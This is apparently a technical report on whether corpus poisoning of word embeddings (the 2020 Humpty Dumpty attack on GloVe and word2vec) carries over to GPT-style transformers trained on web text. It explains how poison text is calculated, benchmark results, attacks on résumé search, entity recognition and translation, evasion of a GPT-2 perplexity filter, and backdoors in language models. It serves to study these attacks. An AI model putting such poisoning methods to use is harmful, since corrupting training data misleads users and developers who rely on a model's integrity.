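# Whether data poisoning of word embeddings transfers to large generative transformers trained on web text

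## Word embeddings, transformers and three meanings of "transfer"

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what the trained model does. One early target was the word embedding, a table that gives each word a list of numbers representing its meaning. In *Humpty Dumpty*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) showed that an attacker who adds a few hundred to a few thousand short word sequences to Wikipedia or Twitter text can change a chosen word's numbers, so that software using the table treats the word as if it meant something else. Large GPT-style generative models also learn from public text, and from far more of it, but they represent words differently. Whether the attack transfers to them depends on that difference and on how "transfer" is defined.

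### How a word becomes a vector

A corpus is a collection of text, such as all of English Wikipedia. A word vector is a list of numbers computed from a corpus, and the simplest way to get one is to count. Choose a window of, say, four words on either side of every occurrence of "cherry", and record how often each other word falls inside it. These are co-occurrence counts; many methods weight them so that close neighbours count for more than distant ones. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give these counts from a Wikipedia corpus:

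| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1683 | 1670 |
| information | 5 | 3982 | 3325 |

Each row is a vector. Cosine similarity compares two vectors by multiplying their entries pairwise, adding up the products (the "dot product"), and dividing by the lengths of both vectors: cos(v, w) = v·w / (|v| |w|). It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Without the division, frequent words would look similar to everything because their counts are generally larger. On the counts above, the cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

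That such numbers track meaning at all rests on the distributional hypothesis, which linguists including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth put forward in the 1950s: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with "ongchoi". Someone who has never met the word, but finds it sautéed with garlic and served over rice, as spinach and chard are, will guess that it is a leafy green. (It is water spinach.)

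Two words can be close in a corpus in two ways. Words that appear together, such as "polar" and "bear", have first-order proximity. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "terrible" and "horrible", have second-order proximity, even if they hardly ever appear together. In one embedding that Schuster and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, "terrible" was among the three nearest words to "horrible", with a cosine similarity of 0.8. But when they ranked words by how strongly each co-occurs with "horrible", correcting for word frequency, "terrible" came 3,675th.

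### GloVe and word2vec

Raw count vectors have one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and most entries are zero. GloVe and word2vec, the two embedding families that the 2020 attack targeted, produce much shorter vectors, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers long.

GloVe starts from the full table of counts. Each time two words appear within the window at distance d, it adds 1/d to their shared count C. It gives every word a word vector w and a context vector c, each with a correction term b that accounts for how common the word is. It then adjusts all of these to bring w·c + b + b′ as close as possible to log C for each pair of words. The finished embedding of a word is the sum of its two vectors.

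Word2vec learns directly from the text, without building the table. Its best-known variant is skip-gram, which *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) introduced as a task of predicting the words around a given word. The 2020 experiments use skip-gram with negative sampling, which instead estimates the probability that two words, such as "apricot" and "jam", are real neighbours. This probability is 1/(1 + e^(−c·w)), where c and w are the two words' vectors, so it rises with their dot product. When "apricot jam" appears in the corpus, a training step increases the dot product of the two vectors. The same step reduces the dot product of the "apricot" vector with those of a few words drawn at random, such as "Tolstoy". Over many millions of steps, the vectors of words with similar contexts move closer together. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram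 Model* (2020) derives this convergence from the training rule. After training, only the vectors are used.

Both methods depend on the table of co-occurrence counts, although only GloVe builds it. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that skip-gram with negative sampling in effect compresses a matrix computed from these counts. Word order has little effect on either method. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), noting that one cannot get "Air Canada" by combining the vectors for "Canada" and "Air". A string of words that no person would write therefore affects the vectors as much as a sentence does, if the right words are near each other.

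In what follows, a static word embedding is any such table: one fixed vector per word, whatever sentence the word stands in.

### What a GPT-style transformer does instead

GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer. A transformer is a neural network whose central operation is attention, explained below. A GPT-style transformer is a language model, meaning it computes a probability for every possible next word given the words so far. For example, after "and thanks for all the", a model might assign 0.70 to "fish", 0.10 to "memories" and 0.05 to "support" (Heintz, 2026, *LLM LE2 VT2026 Basics*).

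The computation begins by splitting the text into tokens. Common words usually stay whole, while rare, misspelt or invented ones are broken into pieces. Lecture slides from Shandong University show "laern" split into "la" and "ern", and "Transformerify" into "Transformer" and "ify". GloVe would give an invented word its own vector, but a transformer receives the word as a sequence of fragments that it shares with other words.

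The model then looks up a vector for each token in an input embedding table. This table has one fixed row per token, so a GPT-style model contains something very like a static embedding at the bottom. The model also uses information about each token's position, and it passes the vectors through a stack of layers, or blocks. In each block, attention adds to each vector a weighted mixture of information from the vectors at other positions, with weights that depend on the tokens. A GPT-style model mixes in information only from earlier positions, since its task is to predict the next token. A final step turns the last vector into next-token probabilities.

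During training, the model processes text, and at every position an algorithm compares the predicted probabilities with the actual next token. It then adjusts the input table and all the blocks together to make that token more probable. The correct answers come from the text itself, as they do for word2vec, but here the goal is prediction and the vectors are a by-product.

A static embedding has a single vector for "bank", which has to cover both the bank that gives out loans and the bank of a river (Surdeanu and Valenzuela-Escárcega, 2024, *Contextualized Embeddings and Transformer Networks*). A transformer's input table also has just one row for "bank", but its blocks compute a vector that changes with the sentence, called a contextual representation. By the upper layers, the vector at "bank" in "the flood rose over the river bank" differs from the one in "she paid her wages into the bank",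 because attention has mixed in "flood" and "river" in the first sentence and "paid" and "wages" in the second.

The word that determines what a pronoun refers to sometimes comes after the pronoun. Slides from Vassar College (2025) use the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where "it" is the chicken. If "tired" is changed to "wide", "it" is the road. A GPT-style model therefore cannot determine what "it" refers to in the vector at "it", only in the vectors at later positions. This means that information such a model has computed about a word may be in the vectors at other positions.

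Static and contextual word vectors differ widely. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that in three early models, including GPT-2, one fixed vector per word explained on average less than 5% of the variance in that word's contextual representations. A static pattern may still survive in the average over many sentences, and how much of it survives helps determine which steps of the 2020 attack still work on a transformer.

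Pretraining is next-token training on a very large corpus, much of it from the web. Post-training follows, which includes fine-tuning on example answers, training on human or automated preferences, and reinforcement learning. It turns a model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks. Poison planted in web text enters during pretraining, so it must survive post-training for users to notice its effects.

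### Kinds of poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a glossary of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data. It then sorts attacks by effect. In a backdoor attack, the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass all of them. Untriggered poisoning is meant to change the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs.

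The 2020 attack is mainly untriggered poisoning, because Schuster and colleagues set out to make models that use the poisoned embedding fail on unmodified inputs. In one of their scenarios, however, a job applicant invents a word, poisons the corpus so that the word's embedding is close to that of a sought-after skill, and then puts the word in his own résumé. Because nobody else will use the word, it works much like a trigger, even though the attack works by changing the word's meaning.

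Researchers report the amount of poison either as a count of planted documents or as a rate, the planted share of all training tokens. A thousand planted texts of 100 tokens each make up 0.01% of a corpus of one billion tokens, and 0.00001% of a corpus of one trillion. An attacker needs more poison for a larger corpus if success depends on the rate, but not if it depends on the count. Researchers usually give the result as an attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. This figure means little without the rule used to decide whether the behaviour has appeared, and these rules vary considerably.

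"Corpus poisoning", the phrase in the subtitle of the 2020 paper, has since gained a second meaning. Many current systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component fetches documents from an index and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Researchers now often use "corpus poisoning" to mean planting documents in that index. This attack doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends when someone deletes the document. In the vocabulary of Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker controls a resource at answer time, not the training data. Because the attack involves no training, its success is not evidence about what a model learns from poisoned text. This report uses "corpus poisoning" in its older sense, the poisoning of training text.

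### What "transfer" could mean

Suppose an attacker can only add text to public pages from which a developer will draw a pretraining corpus, and cannot directly change the weights, the training code or the user's prompt. Can the added text change how the resulting transformer treats a chosen word in ordinary sentences?

"Humpty Dumpty: Controlling Word Meanings via Corpus Poisoning" (2020) leaves open whether its attack transfers to large generative transformers. It sets aside contextual embeddings because static ones are "faster to train and easier to store" and because many of the systems it targets use static ones by design. It considers using GPT-2 to filter implausible sentences out of the corpus as a defence, but objects that language models also learn from public data and so can also be poisoned. Its conclusion adds that the problem "may affect other transfer-learning models trained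 on malleable data, e.g., language models". The paper tests neither claim about language models. Where it says that attacks "transfer", the reported transfer is from one static embedding to another, for instance from word2vec to GloVe.

People who cite the attack as a warning about large language models may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

In the narrowest sense, **same-text transfer**, the same sequences that move a word in a static embedding also change its meaning in a transformer. Showing this would require computing the sequences with the 2020 paper's method, adding them to a corpus, pretraining one transformer on that corpus and another on the clean one, and comparing how the two handle the word in normal prose. The test sentences have to differ from the planted ones, because a model may memorise the planted strings without handling the word any differently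 elsewhere. A shift in the input embedding table would not be proof either, since the blocks above can compensate.

**Same-goal transfer** drops the requirement about the text. The attacker may write anything, including fluent articles with false claims, as long as the model ends up treating the word differently on ordinary inputs. If the word is a company's name, evidence would be a poisoned model that mistakes the name for a town's, or links it to a scandal that never happened, when an unsuspecting user asks a plain question, while a model trained on clean text does not. This claim matters most in practice because an attacker has no reason to care whether the method is based on attacks on GloVe.

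I use **general exposure** to mean only that planted text can change some behaviour of a transformer. A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger is enough to show this, even if no word has changed its meaning.

Same-text transfer would imply same-goal transfer, which would imply general exposure, but the reverse implications do not hold. Proof that a backdoor works does not show that anyone can shift the meaning of an everyday word, and a failed attempt with the 2020 sequences would not show that better-written text also fails.

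It also matters whether the word is new. The 2020 attack worked on both invented and existing words, but these are very different tests for a transformer. If the attacker wrote every sentence in the corpus that contains a new name, pretraining is working as intended when the model learns the attacker's meaning. An established word already has perhaps millions of honest uses, so the planted text has to outweigh them or appear in contexts they do not cover.

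## The 2020 attack that changed word meanings in GloVe and word2vec

An attacker can add text to a corpus but does not control the training that turns it into word vectors. Finding effective text by trial and error would be slow. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), who introduced GloVe, report that one training pass on a six-billion-token corpus took 14 minutes on a 32-core machine, and they ran 100 passes for vectors of the size they timed. Testing a single edit at this scale would take almost a day, and an attacker has many possible edits to compare. Schuster and colleagues therefore derived a formula that estimates, from co-occurrence counts alone, how close two words will be after training, which lets an attacker calculate what text to add.

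The attacker in this scenario must know which public corpus the victim will train on and be able to add short word sequences to it. He does not need to know the embedding algorithm, its settings or the details of the software that will use the vectors, as Topcuoglu and Lunsford point out in *CY 7790, Lecture 13* (2021), a set of university course notes. He aims either to make one word a top-ranked neighbour of another or to move a word from one cluster of meanings to another, for instance from companies to places.

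### Why the counts fix the vectors

GloVe fits the dot product of two word vectors, w·c, plus two correction terms, b and b′, to log C, where C is the pair's distance-weighted count. Pennington and colleagues justify the logarithm with an example. In a corpus of six billion tokens, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" is 0.085 times as likely. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratios are 1.36 and 0.96. These ratios distinguish "ice" from "steam" better than the raw probabilities do. Taking the logarithm turns each ratio into a difference, which vectors can represent by subtraction, so the dot product of "solid" with "ice" should exceed its dot product with "steam" by log 8.9, or about 2.2, apart from the correction terms.

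The complete GloVe objective is a weighted sum of squared errors over all pairs of words:

J = Σ f(C) · (w·c + b + b′ − log C)²

The weight f(C) is (C/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 for counts of 100 or more. A pair with a count of 1 has a weight of about 0.03, and a pair with a count of 10 has a weight of about 0.18. Pairs of words that never occur together have a weight of zero, so training skips them. They make up 75–95% of the table, depending on the corpus and vocabulary.

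GloVe fits the logarithm of how often two words co-occur, so raising a count from 1 to 10 changes the fitted value as much as raising another from 1,000 to 10,000, but takes only 9 extra co-occurrences instead of 9,000. Pairs of words that rarely co-occur are therefore the easiest for an attacker to change. However, GloVe gives little weight to very low counts, so a pair that co-occurs only once hardly affects the result. The attacker has to add the pair repeatedly, and placing the words close together helps, because two words five positions apart add only a fifth as much to their count as two adjacent words.

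Skip-gram with negative sampling fits a closely related matrix. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, derive its entries from the training rule. Take one word and one context word, and call the dot product of their vectors x. Suppose the corpus contains them as neighbours N(w,c) times. At each of these occurrences, training raises x, and with it the estimated probability σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) that the pair is real. For every real pair, the algorithm also draws k random context words as negative examples. If the two words occur N(w) and N(c) times among T pairs overall, this particular combination comes up as a negative example about k·N(w)·N(c)/T times, and each time training lowers x. The upward and downward pushes balance when

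N(w,c) · σ(−x) = k · (N(w)·N(c)/T) · σ(x)

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) equals e^x, this gives

x = log [ N(w,c)·T / (N(w)·N(c)) ] − log k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. Skip-gram therefore tries to factorise a matrix of PMI values, each lowered by the same constant, by finding short vectors whose dot products reproduce the matrix entries.

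PMI also shows why common words are harder to move. In a hypothetical corpus with a billion pairs, a context word that occurs 100,000 times would co-occur by chance 0.1 times with a rare word that has 1,000 occurrences, and 100 times with a common word that has a million. Suppose an attacker plants 50 co-occurrences with each. If the rare word had never appeared with the context word before, its PMI is now about 6. The common word's PMI rises from 0 to only about 0.4 if the two had previously co-occurred exactly as often as chance predicts.

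The derivation is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its own best value. *InfiniteWalk* (2020), a paper on network embeddings, states the condition as at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary, and adds that later work relaxes the assumptions. Vectors used in practice have far fewer dimensions. Levy and Goldberg measured the effect by training skip-gram on 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With one negative example per pair, 100-dimensional vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 31.4%, and 1,000-dimensional vectors missed it by 7.4%. With 15 negative examples, the gaps were 7.8% and 6.0%. Levy and Goldberg note that when the vectors have too few dimensions to fit every pair, errors on frequent pairs worsen the objective more than errors on infrequent ones. An attacker who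 plans with PMI is therefore relying on an approximation and has to retrain the embeddings to check that it is good enough.

GloVe's fit looks much like skip-gram's. Its correction terms account for how common each word is, so w·c roughly reflects how much more often two words occur together than their frequencies predict. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) accordingly groups GloVe and skip-gram with the older method of compressing a PMI matrix directly, as static methods related to that matrix.

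### A formula for distance

These results concern the dot product of one word's word vector with another word's context vector. The attacker cares about something else, the similarity of two finished embeddings. In GloVe a finished embedding is the sum w + c, so the dot product of two words u and v expands into four parts:

(w_u + c_u)·(w_v + c_v) = (w_u·c_v + c_u·w_v) + (w_u·w_v + c_u·c_v)

Training fits the products in the first bracket to the co-occurrence count of u and v, so these products reflect first-order proximity. The products in the second bracket don't appear in the training objective. They become large when u and v have to produce similar dot products with the same other words, so they reflect second-order proximity.

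The formula that Schuster and colleagues use has the same two ingredients. Its first-order term measures how strongly u and v co-occur after a correction for how common each of them is. Its second-order term is the cosine similarity between the rows of u and v in a table of corrected log counts. Negative and undefined entries in that table become zero, a common treatment that deals with the fact that the logarithm of a zero count is minus infinity. The estimate of embedding similarity is the average of the two terms:

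estimated proximity = ½ · (first-order term) + ½ · (second-order term)

Researchers had long known of corpus statistics that correlate with embedding distances, but an attacker needs a statistic that moves the vectors when it is changed. In natural text, words that appear together also tend to appear in similar contexts, so a statistic may track distance across thousands of ordinary words without influencing it. Planted text can break that pattern because the attacker can raise one quantity without changing the other. Even in natural text, "terrible" and "horrible" are close neighbours in the embedding despite their low PMI. An attacker who measured success by the PMI between two words could raise it very high and still find, after training, that the vectors had moved less than hoped.

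Schuster and colleagues established this by changing the corpus to raise the formula's value, retraining the embedding, and measuring where the words ended up. Correlations in a clean corpus could not have established it.

### A small worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has only four context words, and the target word's row of association scores is (3, 2, 1, 0). The attacker invents a word and plants text that gives it the row (2, 2, 0, 0). The dot product is 3·2 + 2·2 + 1·0 + 0·0 = 10. The rows' lengths are √14 and √8, so the second-order term is 10/(√14·√8), or about 0.94. If the two words also appear together often enough for a first-order term of 0.4, the estimated proximity is (0.94 + 0.4)/2, or about 0.67.

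What should the attacker add next? Raising one entry of the new word's row by 1 has very different effects depending on the entry:

| Entry raised | New row | Second-order term | Estimated proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| first | (3, 2, 0, 0) | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| second | (2, 3, 0, 0) | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| third | (2, 2, 1, 0) | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| fourth | (2, 2, 0, 1) | 0.89 | 0.65 |

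The third entry is the best one to raise, even though the target's own score there is low, because the new word has nothing there yet. Raising the second entry does harm because it would weight the new word too heavily toward one context. The second-order term is already close to its maximum of 1, but planting the two words side by side until the first-order term reaches 0.5 would raise the estimate to 0.72, more than any single change in the table.

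An existing word is harder to move than an invented one, because the attacker can add text but not remove what is already there. Take a word with the row (0, 0, 2, 6), whose cosine similarity to the target is 0.08. Raising its first two entries by 2 each gives (2, 2, 2, 6) and a similarity of only 0.46, compared with 0.94 for the invented word, which had only those two entries. The similarity stays lower because the word's old contexts still count towards its meaning. The attacker can dilute them further by planting more text.

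### From a goal to a poisoned embedding

The attacker starts with a goal for the word vectors, such as making a chosen word the nearest neighbour of "horrible", and expresses it in terms of the formula. For the word to become a top neighbour, its estimated proximity must exceed that of the words currently in the top places. To change clusters, the word must move closer to words of one kind and further from words of another.

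The attack then searches for a set of changes to the counts that meets the goal with little added text. A vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words has too many combinations to try them all, so the search is greedy. Starting from no changes, it repeatedly adds the increase that brings the largest gain for the amount of text required, much as in the table above. It stops when the estimate is high enough or the added text reaches its limit. A greedy search may miss the solution that requires the least text, but it uses only arithmetic on counts and no training.

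The attacker next adds short word sequences to the corpus to produce the desired counts. The sequences don't have to be grammatical. In their experiments, Schuster and colleagues added them to their own copies of a corpus, not to live websites. They then trained the embedding from scratch on the modified text and looked up the word's new neighbours. Only this last step shows whether the attack worked, because the earlier steps rely on the formula.

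### The benchmark on 100 word pairs

Schuster and colleagues tested the attack on 100 pairs of words, trying to make the first word in each pair a close neighbour of the second. The corpus was Wikipedia, and for the results below each attack could add at most 1,250 sequences of up to 11 words. The score is the first word's rank among the second word's nearest neighbours, where 1 is the nearest.

| | GloVe | Skip-gram |
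|---|---|---|
| Median rank before the attack | about 192,000 | about 183,000 |
| Median rank after the attack | 2 | 37 |
| Pairs in the top ten after the attack | 72 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

Pennington and colleagues kept the 400,000 most frequent words in most of their experiments, so a rank near 190,000 is about what a randomly chosen word would have, and the pairs were unrelated before the attack. Afterwards, at least half of the attacked words in GloVe were the nearest or second-nearest neighbour of their target. Because the words had ranks before the attack, they already had vectors and contexts in unpoisoned text, so the result does not depend on the easier case of invented words.

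Even if every sequence had the full 11 words, the attacker would add only 13,750 words, which is less than one in 100,000 in a 1.5-billion-token copy of Wikipedia like the one Levy and Goldberg used. So few words are enough because the attacker targets only the few counts that determine one word's position and can ignore the hundreds of thousands of other rows in the table. The size of the corpus therefore matters less than how often the chosen words occur in it.

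Skip-gram was clearly harder to attack. The attack failed to bring 65 of 100 pairs into the top ten, although a move from about 183,000th to 37th is still a drastic change. Part of the reason for skip-gram's resistance may be that its users normally discard the context vectors. GloVe adds them to the word vectors, so planting two words side by side contributes directly to the similarity of their embeddings. Skip-gram training also involves more chance, because the software draws its negative examples at random.

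Schuster and colleagues also compared attacks that used only one of the formula's terms with attacks that used both. Using both worked best for GloVe, as expected from the expansion above.

### When the attacker lacks the algorithm or the corpus

A real attacker would rarely know exactly how the victim trains the embedding. Schuster and colleagues found that sequences computed for one static embedding method also moved word vectors in others, including between GloVe and word2vec. Only the training algorithm changes in these tests, but the algorithms all derive their vectors from nearly the same statistics.

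Independent work makes this success less surprising. In *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan traced much of the apparent advantage of neural embeddings over older count-based methods to design choices and settings rather than to the algorithms. Count-based methods improved by similar amounts when they used the same choices. If a change of settings can matter as much as a change of algorithm, an attack that works without knowledge of the settings has a fair chance of working without knowledge of the algorithm.

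The attack also worked when the attacker had only a 10% sample of the corpus. In a random tenth of the text, N(w,c), N(w), N(c) and T all shrink to about a tenth, and these factors cancel in N(w,c)·T/(N(w)·N(c)), so the sample gives roughly the same PMI as the whole corpus. In GloVe, every log C falls by the same constant, which the correction terms can absorb. Estimates for rare pairs are less reliable, because two words that co-occur five times in the full corpus will co-occur 0.5 times on average in the sample, and in many samples they won't co-occur at all.

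### Effects on software that uses the embedding

A change in a word's rank causes harm only when a program relies on it. Schuster and colleagues tested three kinds of program, and in each case they poisoned only the text used to train the embedding. Topcuoglu and Lunsford describe this as an attack on two-level transfer learning. The poison changes the embedding, which then changes the behaviour of a separate system.

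Their résumé search uses query expansion. When a recruiter types in a skill, the search engine adds the words whose vectors are closest to it, so the search also finds people who used a synonym. Once the applicant's invented word is one of the skill's nearest neighbours, the search engine adds it to the query and finds it only in his résumé. Schuster and colleagues manipulated search results in this way. The word's rank among the neighbours matters more than its exact distance, because a word ranked too low to be added has no effect on the search.

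A named-entity recogniser marks the names in running text and labels them as people, companies, places and so on. Word vectors are only part of its input, and it does not look words up in a list of neighbours. Pennington and colleagues took a recogniser with hundreds of thousands of hand-designed features and added GloVe vectors for the five words around each position. Its F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of its labels that were right, rose from 73.4 to 82.2 on the MUC7 test collection, but only from 85.4 to 88.3 on the collection from the CoNLL-2003 shared task. A poisoned vector can therefore influence such a system considerably, but the system's output also depends on the surrounding words and the other features.

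The attack on named-entity recognition used the cluster version of the goal. Schuster and colleagues moved a company name's vector away from those of other companies to hide the name from the recogniser, and towards them to make it more visible. (One passage in the paper has "locations" for the second case, but the results table has corporations, which also fits the purpose.) Both attacks had the intended effect, so the method can suppress a label as well as produce one. Neither attack poisoned the recogniser's own training data.

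The attack on translation exploits the similar shapes of embeddings in different languages. A translation program uses known word pairs to learn a mapping from, say, the English vector space to the Spanish one. It translates an English word by mapping its vector and choosing the nearest Spanish word. If an invented English word lies next to an existing one, the mapping carries both to almost the same place. The attacker therefore has to poison only one language and doesn't need to know anything about the mapping. Schuster and colleagues showed that they could make invented words translate to words they had chosen, whatever the target language.

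The résumé and translation attacks use invented words. The named-entity attack is harder because the other words in the sentence are unchanged and may still let the recogniser label the poisoned name correctly.

### Filtering with GPT-2

The basic attack plants strings of words that no one would write, so a defender could filter out improbable text before training. Schuster and colleagues tested this defence, using GPT-2 to measure how probable the text was.

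The usual measure is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of a sequence. If the model assigns every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50, as though it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens each time. Fluent, predictable prose has lower perplexity than a jumble of words. The filter discards any sequence whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

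When the filter was set to catch 80% of the plain attack sequences, it also removed 20% of the real corpus. Against an attack with 1,250 sequences, it would leave about 250 in place. The Wikipedia copy that Levy and Goldberg used has 77.5 million sentences, so a defender would discard 15.5 million of them, or roughly 15,000 genuine sentences for every planted one removed. Plenty of genuine text is improbable by this measure, presumably including lists, unusual names and technical terms. Planted text is so scarce that even a small error rate on genuine text removes far more genuine sentences than planted ones.

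Schuster and colleagues then tested an attacker who adapts to the filter. They produced planted sequences that the language model scored as more natural, and these largely survived filtering even at stricter thresholds, which remove still more of the real corpus. The defence is weak because a perplexity filter penalises odd word order, which GloVe and skip-gram barely use. An attacker can therefore make the order more natural and still change the co-occurrence counts.

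## Which steps of the attack still hold in a transformer

Unlike GloVe and skip-gram, a GPT-style transformer depends heavily on word order, so text that moves a word in a static embedding may do little to a transformer, or do something else. Word order is one of five points on which the 2020 attack depends:

| What the attack needs | GloVe and word2vec | GPT-style transformer |
|---|---|---|
| A formula that links counts to distances | Exists, and is good enough to plan with | Exists only for the early training of simplified models |
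| A separate vector for every word | Yes, even for invented words | Mostly for common words; rarer ones share pieces |
| One vector for all uses of a word | Yes | Only at the bottom and top of the network |
| Meaning that follows co-occurrence counts | Yes, by construction | On average over many sentences |
| Indifference to word order | Nearly complete | Perhaps early in training |

### Calculating the poison in advance

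With the formula, Schuster and colleagues needed 3.5 minutes on average to find the changes in co-occurrence counts for a GloVe attack of up to 1,250 sequences. They could also check the result, because counting co-occurrences and training an embedding took about four hours on 12 processor cores. An attacker who targets a large language model has no such formula and cannot afford a pretraining run to test a guess.

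The effect of poisoning on next-token training can also be calculated, but only in the simplest case. If a context occurs n times in the corpus and token j follows it n_j times, the training loss for this context is −Σ n_j log p_j, which is smallest when each predicted probability p_j equals n_j/n. If the context is a single word that occurs 1,000 times, and an attacker adds 50 occurrences followed by a token that never followed it before, the loss-minimizing probability of that token rises from 0 to 50/1,050, or 4.8%. For a word that occurs a million times, the same addition raises it to only 0.005%. Common words are therefore harder to shift, as they are under PMI.

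A transformer, however, predicts from all the preceding text it is given, often thousands of tokens. Almost every context of that length occurs only once, so the network has to treat similar contexts alike, and which contexts it treats as similar depends on all of its weights. A formula for the attacker would have to give how one planted sentence changes predictions in every other sentence, and nobody has derived one for a full-size model.

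The closest thing to a formula for calculating a transformer's weights from its training text comes from *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026), which approximates the weights early in training by combining three tables computed from the corpus. The first table records how often one token directly follows another ("red" and "truck"), the second how similar two tokens are in what comes before them ("happy" and "sad"), and the third how often one token appears anywhere earlier in the text than another ("pond" and "fish"). Im, Oh and colleagues tested the approximation on a three-layer model trained on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. The model had attention and information about token positions, but it lacked the feed-forward networks, which process each position's vector separately, and the multiple attention operations per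 layer that full-size models have. At a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between calculated and actual weights never fell below 0.998. At a rate ten times higher, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes through the data.

That fit is very good, but the model had hardly learned to predict. Its loss had fallen from 8.00, the level for guessing uniformly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, a perplexity of about 210. Im and colleagues also compared their tables with Pythia-1.4B, an open language model that does have feed-forward networks and multiple attention operations per layer. The match was strong early in training, but the model's representations then drifted away from the tables, starting in the earlier layers.

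The approximation also lacks the logarithm that let the 2020 attack work with so little planted text. GloVe and skip-gram fit logarithms, so a few dozen planted co-occurrences greatly change the value for a rare pair. In the first table of Im and colleagues, the entry for "j directly follows i" is P(i)·P(j|i) − P(i)/|V|, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. Fifty planted pairs raise this entry by about 50 divided by the length of the corpus, whether the words are rare or common. If real models start out this way, planted text about a rare word has little effect at first, and its effect grows only as the model's predictions approach the frequencies in the text.

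The lack of an exact formula for a transformer may not stop the attack, since the 2020 results suggest that a rough one can be enough. One target was a word2vec variant that predicts a word from its neighbours, which nobody had shown to factorise any matrix of counts. The attack still moved the median rank from about 220,000 to 204 with 1,250 sequences, and to 26 with 2,500. But the attack worked better when the formula matched the target. When Schuster and colleagues worked from a tenth of Wikipedia and used only the second-order term, sequences computed for GloVe brought the median rank in GloVe to 7, while sequences computed for skip-gram brought it only to 110. If switching between two static methods weakens the attack that much, the same sequences should be even less effective against a transformer.

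An attacker who can write sentences may not need a formula to poison a transformer. GloVe can use a statement of what a word means only as a few more co-occurrences, so the attacker has to work out the counts. A next-token predictor trained on the statement becomes more likely to produce it, or something like it, when a text calls for a description of the word. The attacker can then rely on ordinary writing skill instead of optimisation, but no longer has an estimate of how much text will be enough.

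### Invented words and subword pieces

Invented words are easy targets in a static embedding because only the planted text determines their vectors. A transformer has no separate embedding for "laern", because its tokenizer splits the word into "la" and "ern", which both occur in many other words. Training on planted text about "laern" adjusts the embeddings of both pieces, but so does training on all the other text that contains them, so a few hundred short planted sequences can hardly change the embedding of "la".

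The pieces also carry information about spelling, which the 2020 experiments had to work around. Schuster and colleagues tested whether poison could make an invented company name more visible to a named-entity recogniser, but one of their two recognisers also used the characters of each word. They therefore kept the spelling of real company names and gave those names the invented word's vector, which isolated the vector's effect. With an attack of up to 2,500 sequences, this recogniser identified 25 of the names as companies, compared with 7 when the names had the vector for unknown words. In a transformer, nobody can swap the vector and leave the spelling alone, because the pieces supply both.

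Still, a transformer can learn a new word without changing what its pieces mean elsewhere. Attention can copy information from "la" into the vector at "ern", and later blocks can respond to the combination. Language models routinely do this with surnames and place names that their tokenisers split. The pieces are common, but the combination may occur only in the attacker's text. If so, by the arithmetic above, the best prediction of what follows it is whatever the attacker wrote. The model must learn to distinguish the combination from its parts, which probably takes more examples than learning a separate embedding for a new word.

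A little evidence suggests that splitting words does not break the link between corpus statistics and what a transformer learns. Im and colleagues repeated their small experiment with a vocabulary of 10,000 subword tokens, and the calculated weights again matched the actual ones, with a lowest cosine similarity of 0.998. The experiment covered only associations between tokens, not whether the model combines them into a word with its own meaning.

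The objection mostly lapses for well-known company names and everyday nouns, which usually have their own tokens.

### One meaning for all contexts

GloVe gives each word a single vector, so if poison moves that vector, it affects every use of the word. A transformer can represent the same word differently depending on its context. For example, earlier researchers had found that language models represent the twelve months in a rough circle, in calendar order. "May" distorts the circle somewhat because it is also a verb. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is the month, the circle becomes rounder as the vectors pass through the layers.

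A planted meaning could become one more sense of this kind. To lower its loss on the planted text, a model only has to predict the attacker's words in contexts that resemble the planted ones. The training objective doesn't reward the same change in other contexts, and training on unpoisoned uses of the word counteracts it. The more the poison differs from normal prose, the more easily the model can treat the two differently.

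This makes it harder to change a word's meaning in general and easier to plant a backdoor. A backdoor should affect only inputs that contain the trigger, but an attacker who wants to change what a company's name means in everyone's questions needs the association to spread well beyond the planted contexts. The success of backdoor attacks is therefore poor evidence that an attacker can change a word's meaning in general.

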